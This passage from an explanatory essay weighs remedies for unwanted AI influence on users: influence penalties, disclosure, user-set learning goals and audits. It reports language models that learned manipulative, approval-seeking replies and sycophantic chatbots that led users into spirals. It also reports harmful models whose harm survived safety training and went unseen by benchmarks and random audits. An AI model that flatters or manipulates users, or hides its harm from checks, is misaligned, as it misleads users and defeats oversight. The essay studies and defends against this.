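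The same penalty would discourage an AI from doing everything for the newcomer. Full assistance keeps their belief at 1, and the squared differences from solo practice total 0.29, nine times as much as for teaching. By this measure, help that prevents learning influences the newcomer more than a lesson does. However, it is hard to know what would have happened without the AI. Someone using a robot arm can practise alone for a while, but a recommender has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of a default in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

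A simpler remedy is to leave influence out of the AI's planning, but a robot that assumes people never change can't plan a lesson and may still change them by accident. The language models in the approval experiments had no explicit plan for changing anyone, but trial and error still led them to replies that did so. This remedy therefore works better for a robot that plans with an explicit model of the person than for a system that learns from people's reactions.

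The AI could also show people its model of them and tell them what it is trying to change. For the arm, a message might read, "You seem to expect a faster response, so I'm exaggerating the lag." People who know about the exaggeration can discount it, which could make it less effective. But the AI could tell them the true response instead, and little would be lost unless people can't learn the skill from a description.

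Disclosure is less effective against sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues modelled users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how much. These users spiralled less often, but the risk remained, even with a truthful chatbot. The researchers compare this to a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the strategy. Two of the real people they describe came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. A general warning that chatbots can be sycophantic is also less informative than a notice that a particular reply left out a relevant fact.

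Letting users set the learning goal is the most direct way to address consent. A drone pilot could choose the test, set an end date and ask for a coach that rewards only what the pilot can do alone. Both the pilot and the coach can then check the target skill. But people can't ask for lessons they don't know they need, like the doctor who unknowingly misreads a test. An AI could offer such a lesson and let them decline.

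A goal can also stay in force after the person stops wanting it, as might happen with Alice's ban on unhealthy food. An end date limits this, but by then the AI may already have influenced whether she renews the ban. A record of her original reasons would at least let her compare them with her present ones.

Outside auditors could look for influence that users don't notice, but they would need more than standard tests. When Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on their harmful models, the scores often barely changed. The extra safety training improved some scores without removing the harm. Auditors who sample conversations at random could also miss the harm. If a model misleads 2% of users, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no misled users.

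A better audit would present the model with pairs of users who differ only in how dependent or easily persuaded they seem, and compare the replies. It would also need conversations like those used in training, which developers hold and which may contain private information. Different replies wouldn't prove manipulation, since a good tutor also treats a dependent student differently, perhaps by giving fewer answers. The auditor would have to find out how each student did afterwards, including when working alone. Without that evidence, developers might avoid criticism by giving everyone the same reply, and the students who most needed individual teaching would lose it.
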